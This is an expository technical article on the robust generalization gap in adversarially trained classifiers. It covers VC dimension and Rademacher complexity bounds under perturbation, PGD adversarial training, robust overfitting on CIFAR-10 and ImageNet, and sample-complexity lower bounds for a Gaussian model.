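# Hypothesis-class capacity and the adversarially robust generalization gap

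## Capacity, uniform convergence and robust error

The adversarially robust generalization gap is the difference between a classifier's error rate under attack on new data and its error rate under attack on its training data. An attack here is a small change to an input that leads the classifier to a wrong answer, such as faint noise on a photograph or a sticker on a traffic sign. Classifiers trained to withstand these changes often do so on their training data but not on new data.

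Statistical learning theory usually explains when performance on training data carries over to new data in terms of the capacity of the hypothesis class. The hypothesis class is the set of predictors a learning method chooses from, and its capacity is roughly the variety of labelings those predictors can produce. In ordinary classification, low capacity guarantees a small gap between error on training data and error on new data, and capacity also determines whether learning is possible at all. When an attacker can alter the inputs, low capacity no longer guarantees a small gap, but it is still enough for some methods to learn.

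### Risk with and without an attacker

The usual setting is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Inputs x come from a space X, labels y are +1 or −1, and an unknown distribution D generates pairs (x, y). A learner sees n independent pairs and returns a predictor h. The risk of h is its probability of error on a fresh pair, and its empirical risk is its error rate on the sample:

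R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

R̂(h) = (number of sample pairs with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if some learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, comes within α of the lowest risk in H. The number of examples it needs may depend on α and δ but not on D. The smallest sufficient number is the sample complexity.

To add an attacker, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, use a perturbation map U. For each input x, U(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for x at test time. Their only requirement is that U(x) is never empty. In most applications it contains every point within a distance ε of x. The attacker does not touch the training sample. The robust risk of h is the probability that a fresh example has some allowed perturbation on which h errs:

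R_U(h) = P[h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)]

The robust error on the sample, R̂_U(h), is the fraction of training examples x for which h misclassifies at least one perturbation in U(x). The robust generalization gap is R_U(h) − R̂_U(h), where R_U(h) is the population robust error. If U(x) contains only x, these definitions reduce to the ordinary training error and generalization gap.

The goal is to find a predictor whose robust risk is at most α above the lowest in H. The problem is realizable when some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk; the agnostic setting does not assume this. A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return any predictor, such as a majority vote among several members. The most natural proper learner is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the hypothesis in H with the fewest robust errors on the sample. RERM is the idealized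 form of adversarial training, which fits a model to perturbed copies of its training data.

As a small example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with label +1 when x ≥ 0.5 and −1 otherwise. The threshold hypothesis h_t predicts +1 when x ≥ t and −1 otherwise, and the attacker may move a point by at most ε = 0.1. The threshold at 0.5 has zero ordinary risk, but its robust risk is 0.2 because the attacker can push any point between 0.4 and 0.6 across it. No other threshold has lower robust risk, so the problem is agnostic. Suppose the sample consists of five points, at 0.05, 0.22, 0.37, 0.71 and 0.93. None lies within 0.1 of the threshold at 0.5, so its robust error on the sample is zero. Its ordinary gap is therefore zero and its robust gap is 0.2. Five random draws all miss the interval between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 100 draws, that probability is about two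 in ten billion.

### Measuring the capacity of a class

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the left point of a pair +1 and the right point −1. Halfspaces, which classify points by their side of a flat boundary, have d = p + 1 in p dimensions.

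A class of finite VC dimension d can produce at most (en/d)^d of the 2ⁿ possible labelings of n ≥ d points, a bound that is polynomial in n. Sauer, Shelah, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved this lemma independently. On 100 points, thresholds produce 101 of about 10³⁰ possible labelings.

The dual VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of points and hypotheses, is the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which some point in X produces each possible pattern of labels. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, recalls Assouad's result that it is less than 2^(d+1), where d is the VC dimension. For some classes it is exponential in d, but for linear predictors the two dimensions are equal or polynomially related.

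Rademacher complexity measures capacity by a different experiment. Attach a fair random sign σᵢ to each sample point and ask how well the best hypothesis in the class can match the signs:

Rad_S(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The score is 0 for a single hypothesis, which cannot adapt to the signs, and 1 for a class that shatters the sample. Rad_n(H) is the average score over samples of size n. Unlike the VC dimension, it depends on the data distribution. VC dimension bounds hold for all distributions, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) links this generality to the fact that they are often loose.

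In lecture slides for his course, Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, gives the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad_n(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Population risk is at most empirical risk plus a term for the complexity of the class and a term for the chosen confidence level. A second version of the bound uses the complexity of the class on the actual sample, Rad_S(H), but has a larger confidence term, 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n). VC dimension enters the bound through Massart's lemma, which implies that if H labels n points in at most N ways, its Rademacher complexity is at most √(2 ln N / n).

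For thresholds with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, there are at most 10,001 labelings of the sample, so the complexity term is at most 0.043, and the confidence term is 0.012. A threshold that errs on 2% of the sample therefore has a risk of at most about 7.5%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee is much weaker for a class with d = 100, whose complexity term can reach 0.33 at this sample size and about 0.045 with a million examples. If the class shatters the sample, the complexity term is 1, so the bound places no limit on the risk.

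### Why capacity settles ordinary classification

The standard bound holds for all hypotheses at once, which matters because the learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data. A class has uniform convergence if, as n grows, the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over the class goes to zero at a rate that does not depend on D.

Uniform convergence justifies the simplest learner, empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns the hypothesis ĥ with the fewest errors on the sample. Let h* be the best hypothesis in the class, and suppose that no gap exceeds α in either direction. Then

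R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + α ≤ R̂(h*) + α ≤ R(h*) + 2α.

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk by construction.

Bounding errors is not quite the same task as counting labelings, and the passage between the two deserves attention, because the robust case fails exactly here. The 0-1 loss of h on an example is 1 if h errs and 0 if it does not. Fix the sample, with its labels. From the losses of h on the sample one can read off its predictions: a loss of 0 means h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and a loss of 1 means h(xᵢ) = −yᵢ. Loss patterns and labelings therefore correspond one to one, and the class of losses has the same VC dimension as H. (Mohri's slides have the analogous fact for Rademacher complexity, where the losses have exactly half the complexity of H.)

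A finite VC dimension is also necessary. Suppose H shatters arbitrarily large sets. For any n, take 2n points that H shatters, let D be uniform on them, and choose their labels by coin flips. However the coins land, some hypothesis in H labels all 2n points correctly. But a learner given n samples sees the labels of at most n points, and its prediction on each of the others is wrong with probability 1/2. Any learner therefore has expected risk at least 1/4.

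For binary classification, finite VC dimension, uniform convergence, learnability by ERM and learnability by any method are equivalent. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes this equivalence as the long-standing answer to the most basic question of statistical learning theory. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that the theorem also relates VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence, so that a lower VC dimension leaves room to improve the other three. The number of examples needed grows linearly with the VC dimension d, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reports matching linear growth in the lower bounds. In the agnostic setting, a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ)) / α² is enough.

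### What the supremum changes

The robust loss of h on (x, y) is 1 if h predicts a label other than y anywhere in U(x), and 0 otherwise. It therefore depends on h's predictions at points outside the sample. In the example above, two thresholds that agree on all five sample points can have different robust losses, because one lies close to a sample point and the other does not. Robust loss patterns no longer correspond to labelings of the sample, so the number of labelings of n points does not limit the number of robust loss patterns.

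None of this affects the estimate for a single hypothesis chosen in advance. Its robust losses on the n examples are still independent variables with values 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies for any U. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, robust error on the sample is within 1.4 percentage points of robust risk. For a million hypotheses fixed in advance, a union bound widens the margin only to 3 points. Fresh test data therefore give a sound estimate of a trained network's robust risk, however large its class, provided that one can compute the supremum of the loss over U(x). Practical attacks search U(x) imperfectly and may miss errors. The same guarantee does not hold for the training sample, because the learner used it to choose the hypothesis. Bounding the error is harder when the learner chooses from an infinite class, because a capacity measure must then replace the number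 of hypotheses in the bound.

The relevant capacity measure is v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class, which is the set of robust loss functions of all members of H. Montasser gives the corresponding guarantee that, with a sample of order (v + ln(1/δ)) / α², every hypothesis in H has a robust gap of at most α, and RERM succeeds. Rademacher complexity also carries over to the robust setting. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) gives a general inequality for any class of bounded losses, in which the expected largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. For worst-case losses, this complexity is called adversarial Rademacher complexity. The standard theory therefore still applies, but with the capacity of the robust loss class in place of that of H, so how the robust guarantee compares with the standard one depends on how v compares with d.

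For thresholds they are equal. The robust loss of h_t on a positive example at x changes when t passes x − ε, and on a negative example when t passes x + ε. Each example therefore contributes one cut point on the line of possible thresholds, so n examples divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals and produce at most n + 1 loss patterns. Two examples can't produce all four patterns, so v = 1. The numerical bound given above for thresholds also holds unchanged for robust error. At n = 10,000, with probability at least 95%, no threshold has a robust gap above about 5.5 points.

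Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extended this to halfspaces in p dimensions. They replaced each hypothesis with a "corrupted" version that outputs +1 or −1 where the hypothesis is constant on U(x) and, where the attacker can obtain either label, a special value that always counts as an error. The ordinary risk of the corrupted hypothesis equals the robust risk of the original. A halfspace is robustly correct at x if x lies on the right side of the boundary and farther from it than the attacker can reach. After a suitable scaling, the signed distances from n fixed points to the boundary are linear in the halfspace's p + 1 parameters, so v is at most p + 1. Attacks within a ball in any of the usual norms therefore leave the VC dimension of halfspaces unchanged. If the attacker can move inputs without limit along k independent directions,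 v falls to p + 1 − k, because no classifier can use those directions.

A second favourable case is when every U(x) has at most k points. A sample of n points then has at most nk perturbed copies. The labels a hypothesis gives these copies determine its robust losses, so there are at most (enk/d)^d loss patterns. It follows that v is at most of order d log k, a bound that Montasser credits to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Multiplying k by a thousand adds only about 7d to the logarithm of the pattern count. But a ball of radius ε contains infinitely many points, so the argument gives no bound there. No general bound on v in terms of d alone is possible, since Cullina and colleagues also constructed classes with d = 1 and arbitrarily large v.

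Splitting robust error in two shows more exactly where the difficulty lies. If h errs somewhere in U(x), then either it errs at x or its prediction at some perturbed point differs from its prediction at x. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses this split to bound robust risk by the sum of an ordinary generalization bound, which involves the Rademacher complexity of H, and the probability that some perturbation changes the prediction. Standard capacity measures handle the first term. The second is a population quantity that involves no labels, and bounding the VC dimension of H does not ensure that a sample will give an accurate estimate of it.

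### Learning without uniform convergence

A large v rules out uniform convergence for robust error. In ordinary classification, the coin-flip argument would also rule out learning, but that argument does not carry over to robust error. It relies on H shattering a set of points, so that any labels are possible and the learner cannot predict the ones it has not seen. When the robust loss class shatters a set of labeled examples, the labels are fixed, and may even all be +1, but for every subset of the examples some hypothesis in H is vulnerable on exactly that subset. A learner may therefore know every label without knowing which members of H are robust, yet it may still succeed if it can return a predictor outside H.

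Robust classification is a case of what Vapnik called general learning. A general learning problem consists of a hypothesis class, a set of instances z, and any bounded loss f(h; z), and the learner uses a sample to minimize expected loss. In robust classification, z is the pair (x, y) and f is the robust loss. Many researchers had assumed that uniform convergence was necessary for learning in this framework, except in trivial cases such as a class where one hypothesis has lower loss than all others on every instance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues refuted this by giving nontrivial problems that are learnable without uniform convergence.

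In their main example, the task is to find the centre of a cloud of points when some coordinates are missing. Hypotheses are vectors h of length at most 1 in p dimensions. An instance is a point x with a list of zeros and ones marking which coordinates are visible, and the loss is the distance from h to x over the visible coordinates only. If x is always 0 and each coordinate is visible with probability 1/2, the best hypothesis is h = 0, which has zero risk. If p also exceeds 2ⁿ, then with probability above 0.63 some coordinate is invisible in all n instances. The unit vector along that coordinate has zero loss on the sample but a true risk of 1/2. Uniform convergence therefore fails, and ERM may return this vector.

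The zero vector also fits the sample perfectly, so ERM could return it instead. In infinitely many dimensions, the paper rules this out by adding a small term to the loss that makes the empirical minimizer unique. That minimizer has risk of at least 1/2 at every sample size, while the optimal risk is at most 0.01.

The problem is still learnable by minimizing the empirical loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖h‖², where λ shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows. The penalty keeps the unseen coordinates near zero unless moving them lowers the empirical loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is then of order 1/√(δn) in any number of dimensions. The proof relies on stability instead of comparing risk and empirical risk across the class. Stability here means that replacing one training instance changes the penalized solution's loss on any instance by at most order 1/(λn).

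The equivalence also fails for a weaker form of uniform convergence that covers only functions near the optimum. The lecture slides *Rademacher Complexity* point out that a learner needs tight estimates only for these functions. In a version of the same example with the penalty built into the loss, ERM succeeds even though hypotheses arbitrarily close to the best one have gaps that persist however much data is used.

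In all these examples the successful learner still returns a member of the class. Robust classification sometimes requires an improper learner, which may return a predictor outside the class. Montasser and colleagues give a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, though improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension.

### Three separate questions

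A bound on the robust generalization gap for the whole class H is stronger than a small gap for one trained predictor or the existence of a learner that reaches low robust risk, though discussions often conflate the three. The class-wide bound limits the gap of whatever predictor training produces, and it makes RERM a successful learner. Neither of the weaker properties implies it. When no class-wide bound holds, some hypothesis in H has a large gap on typical samples from some distribution, but a given training procedure may never select such a hypothesis, and the actual data may follow a distribution on which the gaps are small.

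A predictor's gap also differs from its quality. A predictor that always answers +1 is unaffected by any perturbation and has almost no gap, but it is wrong on every negative example. Conversely, suppose we change the best possible classifier for data with noisy labels only at the sample points, so that it fits the noise. If single points have probability zero, its ordinary risk stays optimal while its training error drops to zero, so its gap equals its entire risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accordingly distinguish a learning rule that "generalizes", meaning its empirical risk approaches its true risk, from one that is "consistent", meaning its true risk approaches the best in the class.

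Zhai and colleagues report that a leading method of adversarial training defends almost 100% of training images but fewer than 60% of test images. This result describes one predictor on one distribution. They also cite Cullina and colleagues for the statement that capacity sometimes cannot control the robust gap. That statement concerns the worst hypothesis in a specially constructed class. The construction shows that a gap like the observed one is possible, but it does not explain the observed gap because it does not involve the network, the images or the training procedure.

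## The gap observed in adversarially trained networks since 2018

Researchers have measured the robust generalization gap mostly on image classifiers, and most often on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The usual attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε = 8/255, since the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any coordinate.

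### How adversarial training works

RERM needs the worst perturbation of every training image, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the exact maximum with a search. They state the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, S for the allowed perturbations, and L for a smooth loss that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. In practice the average over the training sample replaces the expectation.

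The inner maximization uses projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the image x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that increases the loss. PGD moves every value a fixed step α in that direction and then clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original:

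x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. A colour value of 120 can therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start is 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value rises to 125, then 127, and is clipped to 128 on each remaining step.

The outer minimization treats the perturbed images as ordinary training data with their original labels and updates the weights by a gradient step. The search starts over each time an image comes up again, because the weights have changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is continuously differentiable and the search finds an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the support for the method is empirical. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the adversarial training loss fell steadily. When they restarted PGD from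 100,000 random points around each of a few test images, the searches ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an inner search that takes one step of size ε and needs less computation than PGD. At large ε, networks trained with FGSM learned to resist the narrow set of perturbations it produces but had no robustness against PGD.

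### Accuracy under attack is an upper bound

Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking each test image and measuring the fraction that the network still classifies correctly. This fraction is an upper bound on true robust accuracy for those images, because a stronger attack might find perturbations that this one missed.

The error can be large. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy is 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Many evaluations now use AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and needs no tuning. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a network with 61.9% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 54.6% under AutoAttack.

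Figures from different papers are hard to compare because the attacks differ. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists CIFAR-10 accuracies between 42% and 73% at ε = 8/255, measured with attacks that range from a single FGSM step to a hundred steps of PGD.

A weak attack also distorts the measured gap, in either direction. If it misses vulnerabilities in 3% of the training images and 8% of the test images, the measured gap is 5 percentage points too small. If the percentages are swapped, the gap is 5 points too large.

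### The early CIFAR-10 figures

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, report that a residual network trained with PGD reaches about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images, a gap of about 49 points. After ordinary training, the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 95.2% accuracy on unaltered test images, so its ordinary gap is at most 4.8 points. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is far too small to explain the difference between the two gaps.

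Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found the same pattern in a network that fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on the test set under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so ordinary misclassification accounts for about 13 points of its 53% robust test error. The other 40 or so points come from images that the network classifies correctly until the attacker changes them. The training set has almost no such images, so the robust generalization gap comes mainly from predictions being less stable on new images.

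The size of the gap varies between datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Schmidt and colleagues obtained about 90% robust test accuracy with a small gap between training and test error. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may have too few images for robust training.

### Robust overfitting

These figures describe networks at the end of training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust test error throughout training. In their standard CIFAR-10 run, they trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training loss kept falling. They named this rise robust overfitting. The problem is rare in ordinary deep learning,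 where practitioners commonly train for as long as they can.

The effect appeared on all four datasets tested. In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and "final" is the average robust test error over the last five epochs. All errors are under ℓ∞ PGD attacks.

| Dataset | ε | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise in points |
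|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figures are less certain than the others because Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train a publicly released network, and its final error fluctuated by about 9 points. Under attacks with perturbations of limited Euclidean (ℓ2) length, robust error rose by 1.2 to 5.7 points on the three smaller datasets and by 31.8 points on ImageNet.

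By contrast, ordinary test error fell slightly between the best and final checkpoints on the three smaller datasets in the table, for example from 13.9% to 13.4% on CIFAR-10. On these datasets, the extra training made the networks more accurate on unaltered images but less robust to adversarial changes, so monitoring ordinary accuracy alone would have given no reason to stop earlier.

The checkpoints at epochs 101 and 200 have the same architecture, and therefore the same hypothesis class H, and were trained on the same sample. The gap still grows between them because training error falls while test error rises. A bound for the whole class covers both checkpoints, but no capacity measure that depends on H alone can explain the difference between them.

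Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, a failure of FGSM training in which the network resists only the weak attack used to train it. Catastrophic overfitting can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images. Robust overfitting occurs with the same attack used in training, so detecting it requires held-out images.

### Early stopping and its rivals

The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint instead of the last one. To choose it without using the test set, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set. The checkpoint chosen this way had 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set itself. (These runs used a smaller network, ResNet-18, which is why the errors are higher than in the table.)

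Early stopping also changed how other methods compared with PGD training. TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary error against robust error, had a reported robust test error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a clear improvement over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint, with the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2020 came from the choice of when to stop training.

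They then tested standard treatments for overfitting on ResNet-18, each at its best setting:

- Penalties on the size of the weights left a final robust test error of 53.0% in the ℓ1 version and 55.2% in the ℓ2 version.
- Cutout, which masks a random patch of each training image, ended at 48.8%.
- Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, ended at 49.1%.
- Semi-supervised training added 500,000 images whose labels came from an ordinary classifier, and ended at 47.1% on average.

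Only the added images matched early stopping at the end of training, and not reliably, since the error varied by more than 4 points over the last epochs. Combining them with early stopping gave an error of 40.2%, the only substantial improvement on early stopping alone. Weaker penalties and masks did not prevent overfitting, and stronger ones kept the network from fitting the data well.

Gentler learning-rate schedules smoothed the curve of robust test error, but the error still rose late in training, and its lowest point was higher than with the abrupt cut. Wider networks had lower robust test error but also overfitted.

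### Accuracies and gaps up to 2026

Added data had shown promise before the work on early stopping. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) cites a result in which unlabeled images improved both robust and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its own experiments measure a different gap, the difference in ordinary test error between an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. This gap shrank as the training set grew.

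Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, cite state-of-the-art results from 2020 and 2021 of about 80% robust training accuracy and 60% robust test accuracy. This gap of 20 points is less than half that of 2018, because training accuracy fell by about 16 points and test accuracy rose by about 13.

More recently, Luo and colleagues compared eight training methods on CIFAR-10, using a Wide ResNet-28-10 and the same schedule for each. Robust test accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 50.7% to 54.6%. The gap, measured with ten steps of PGD, ranged from 2.9 to 10.4 points. Adding each gap to the test accuracy under the same PGD attack gives robust training accuracies of 64% to 68%. Compared with the 2018 figures of 96% in training and 47% in testing, training accuracy is about 30 points lower and PGD test accuracy is 9 to 15 points higher.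 The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but most of the reduction in the gap seems to come from a poorer fit to the training set.

The schedule probably contributes to this. Luo and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 80 and 90, which leaves little time for robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues had found that less of the robust overfitting in TRADES appears under a similar 100-epoch schedule, because training ends before the network has converged.

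Luo and colleagues also repeated the comparison with 500,000 unlabeled images, and again with 50,000 images from a generative model. The table shows results for five of the methods. MART puts more weight on misclassified images, AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images, and SGLR replaces fixed labels with gradually refined probabilities. UIAT uses perturbations that make the network more confident in the correct label. HICAT, which Luo and colleagues propose, adds a correction for misleading image backgrounds. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy, followed by the PGD gap in points.

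| Method | CIFAR-10 only | With unlabeled images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 50.7%, gap 9.5 | 52.3%, gap 8.4 | 52.0%, gap 8.7 |
| AWP | 51.9%, gap 6.9 | 53.8%, gap 5.9 | 53.3%, gap 6.1 |
| UIAT | 52.2%, gap 7.9 | 55.2%, gap 9.0 | 54.6%, gap 9.4 |
| SGLR | 52.1%, gap 9.4 | 54.0%, gap 10.8 | 53.8%, gap 11.3 |
| HICAT | 54.6%, gap 2.9 | 57.6%, gap 2.0 | 58.1%, gap 2.1 |

Both kinds of added data raised the robust test accuracy of all eight methods, by 1.3 to 3.8 points. The gap narrowed for six methods but widened for UIAT and SGLR, presumably because their accuracy rose more on attacked training images than on the test set. Luo and colleagues trained the rival methods themselves, so the ranking depends partly on how well they tuned those methods.

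More generated data helped further. With HICAT and the same network, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 55.4% with 5,000 generated images to 61.3% with 200,000. A much larger network, Wide ResNet-70-16, rose from 57.8% to 62.2% over the same range, so its advantage shrank from 2.5 points to 0.9. Luo and colleagues do not report gaps for these runs. These accuracies are not the highest on record for CIFAR-10, since Luo and colleagues deliberately used a moderate number of generated images, while earlier work had used as many as 100 million.

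The gap remains large on ImageNet. With the Wide ResNet-28-10 and ε = 4/255, it ranged from 8.7 to 19.7 points across the eight methods, and AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 38.9% to 42.9%.

### Small gaps with high robust error

A network can have a small gap because it does badly on both the training set and the test set. In an extreme case on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, and the networks ended up assigning every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. With ten classes of similar size, this prediction is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and test images.

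Early stopping narrows the gap both by lowering robust test error and by ending training while robust training error is still high, so a small gap does not by itself show that a network is robust. The best CIFAR-10 checkpoint of Rice and colleagues still misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images. Stopping much earlier would narrow the gap further but make the classifier worse, since a network that has learned nothing performs equally badly on training and test images.

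Current methods give less extreme examples. Luo and colleagues report their smallest gap for CIFAR-10 without added data, 1.2 points, for HICAT on VGG-16, an older architecture. That network's AutoAttack accuracy is 47.0%, the lowest of any architecture they trained with HICAT without added data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, HICAT has a gap of 3.1 points and an AutoAttack accuracy of 31.2%. Its robust accuracy under PGD is about 40% on the training images and 37% on the test images. Raising test accuracy to the training level would therefore gain about 3 points, and the network would still misclassify about 60% of attacked images in both sets.

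## Data distributions on which robust learning needs more examples

A large robust generalization gap may come from the training method or the hypothesis class. It may also come from the data, if the sample contains too little information for any method to find a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this can happen even on a simple distribution where a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

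### Two Gaussian clouds

In the Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of p coordinates, so positive examples form a round cloud centred on θ and negative examples form an identical cloud centred on −θ. The learner does not know θ. The length of θ is √p, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ is at most a small constant times p^(1/4), so in high dimensions it can be much larger than the signal in a typical coordinate. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε.

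A simple learner multiplies each input by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier:

ŵ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, with prediction sign⟨ŵ, x⟩

Each yᵢxᵢ is θ plus noise. With one example, each weight is unreliable, but the classifier adds up weak evidence from all p coordinates. After rescaling ŵ to length 1, its inner product with θ is about √p/σ, while the noise in a fresh example changes the score by about σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about √p/σ². If σ = c·p^(1/4), this ratio is 1/c² for every p, so a small enough c keeps the ordinary error below 1%.

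An attacker lowers the score most by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight. This removes ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum is close to √p for a typical vector of length 1. The attacker can therefore remove roughly ε√p from a signal of only √p/σ, so with ε fixed, the attack succeeds as p grows. Averaging n examples raises the signal to √p / √(1 + σ²/n), which exceeds ε√p once n is somewhat larger than ε²σ², or of order ε²√p. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for ε up to 1/4, a sample of this order gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. If ε is below p^(−1/4)/4, one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

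### Why no algorithm does much better

The matching lower bound covers every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier. Suppose that nature draws each coordinate of θ from a standard Gaussian distribution. Given the sample, the remaining uncertainty about θ is also Gaussian, with its centre at

μ = n/(n + σ²) · (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Given the training sample, new positive examples follow a Gaussian distribution centred on μ, and new negative examples follow the same distribution centred on −μ. If no coordinate of μ exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on the origin, so every classifier errs half the time on average.

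Whether μ is small enough for this attack depends on the sample size n. Before anyone sees the sample, each coordinate of μ has standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of p such coordinates is typically about √(2 ln p) times this standard deviation. The attack therefore works when n is below a threshold of order ε²σ²/ln p. With σ proportional to p^(1/4), this threshold is of order ε²√p/ln p. The exact theorem gives an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/p)/2 whenever n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln p). A classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of 1/2, so no method does noticeably better than a constant answer at these sample sizes.

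The upper and lower bounds differ only by constants and the factor ln p. The attack depends on the sample but not on the classifier, and it shifts all examples of a class in the same way. The lower bound therefore also holds without attacks on individual examples, if the class means move by up to ε between training and testing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar difference between the sample sizes needed for ordinary and robust learning for a broader family of Gaussian models.

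### The scaling at the size of a CIFAR-10 image

A CIFAR-10 image has p = 3,072 colour values, so √p is about 55, ln p is about 8 and √p/ln p is about 7. With its constants included, the lower bound is uninformative at this size, because with σ = p^(1/4) and ε = 1/4 it rules out learning only for n below 0.05, which is less than one example. Schmidt and colleagues prove that 64ε²√p examples are sufficient when the noise is at most p^(1/4)/32, which is about 222 examples at the same ε. The theorem establishes how the number of examples grows with dimension. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16 times as many values, which makes √p four times as large and √p/ln p about three times as large.

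A direct calculation for the averaging classifier shows the size of the effect. Let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, with p = 3,072, σ = 4.8 and ε = 1/4. Training on one example gives an ordinary error of about 1% and a robust error of about 48%. Training on five examples brings the robust error below 1%. At the larger image size, with σ doubled to 9.6 in proportion to p^(1/4), training on one example still gives an ordinary error of about 1%, but the robust error rises to about 99%.

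The classifier built from one example is also robustly correct on that example, because its score there is about 24p and the attacker can reduce it by only about p. At p = 3,072, its robust generalization gap is therefore about 48 points, compared with an ordinary gap of about 1 point. Adversarially trained networks show a similar pattern, but here the classifier is linear and there is no difficulty in optimization.

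### Information in the sample and capacity of the class

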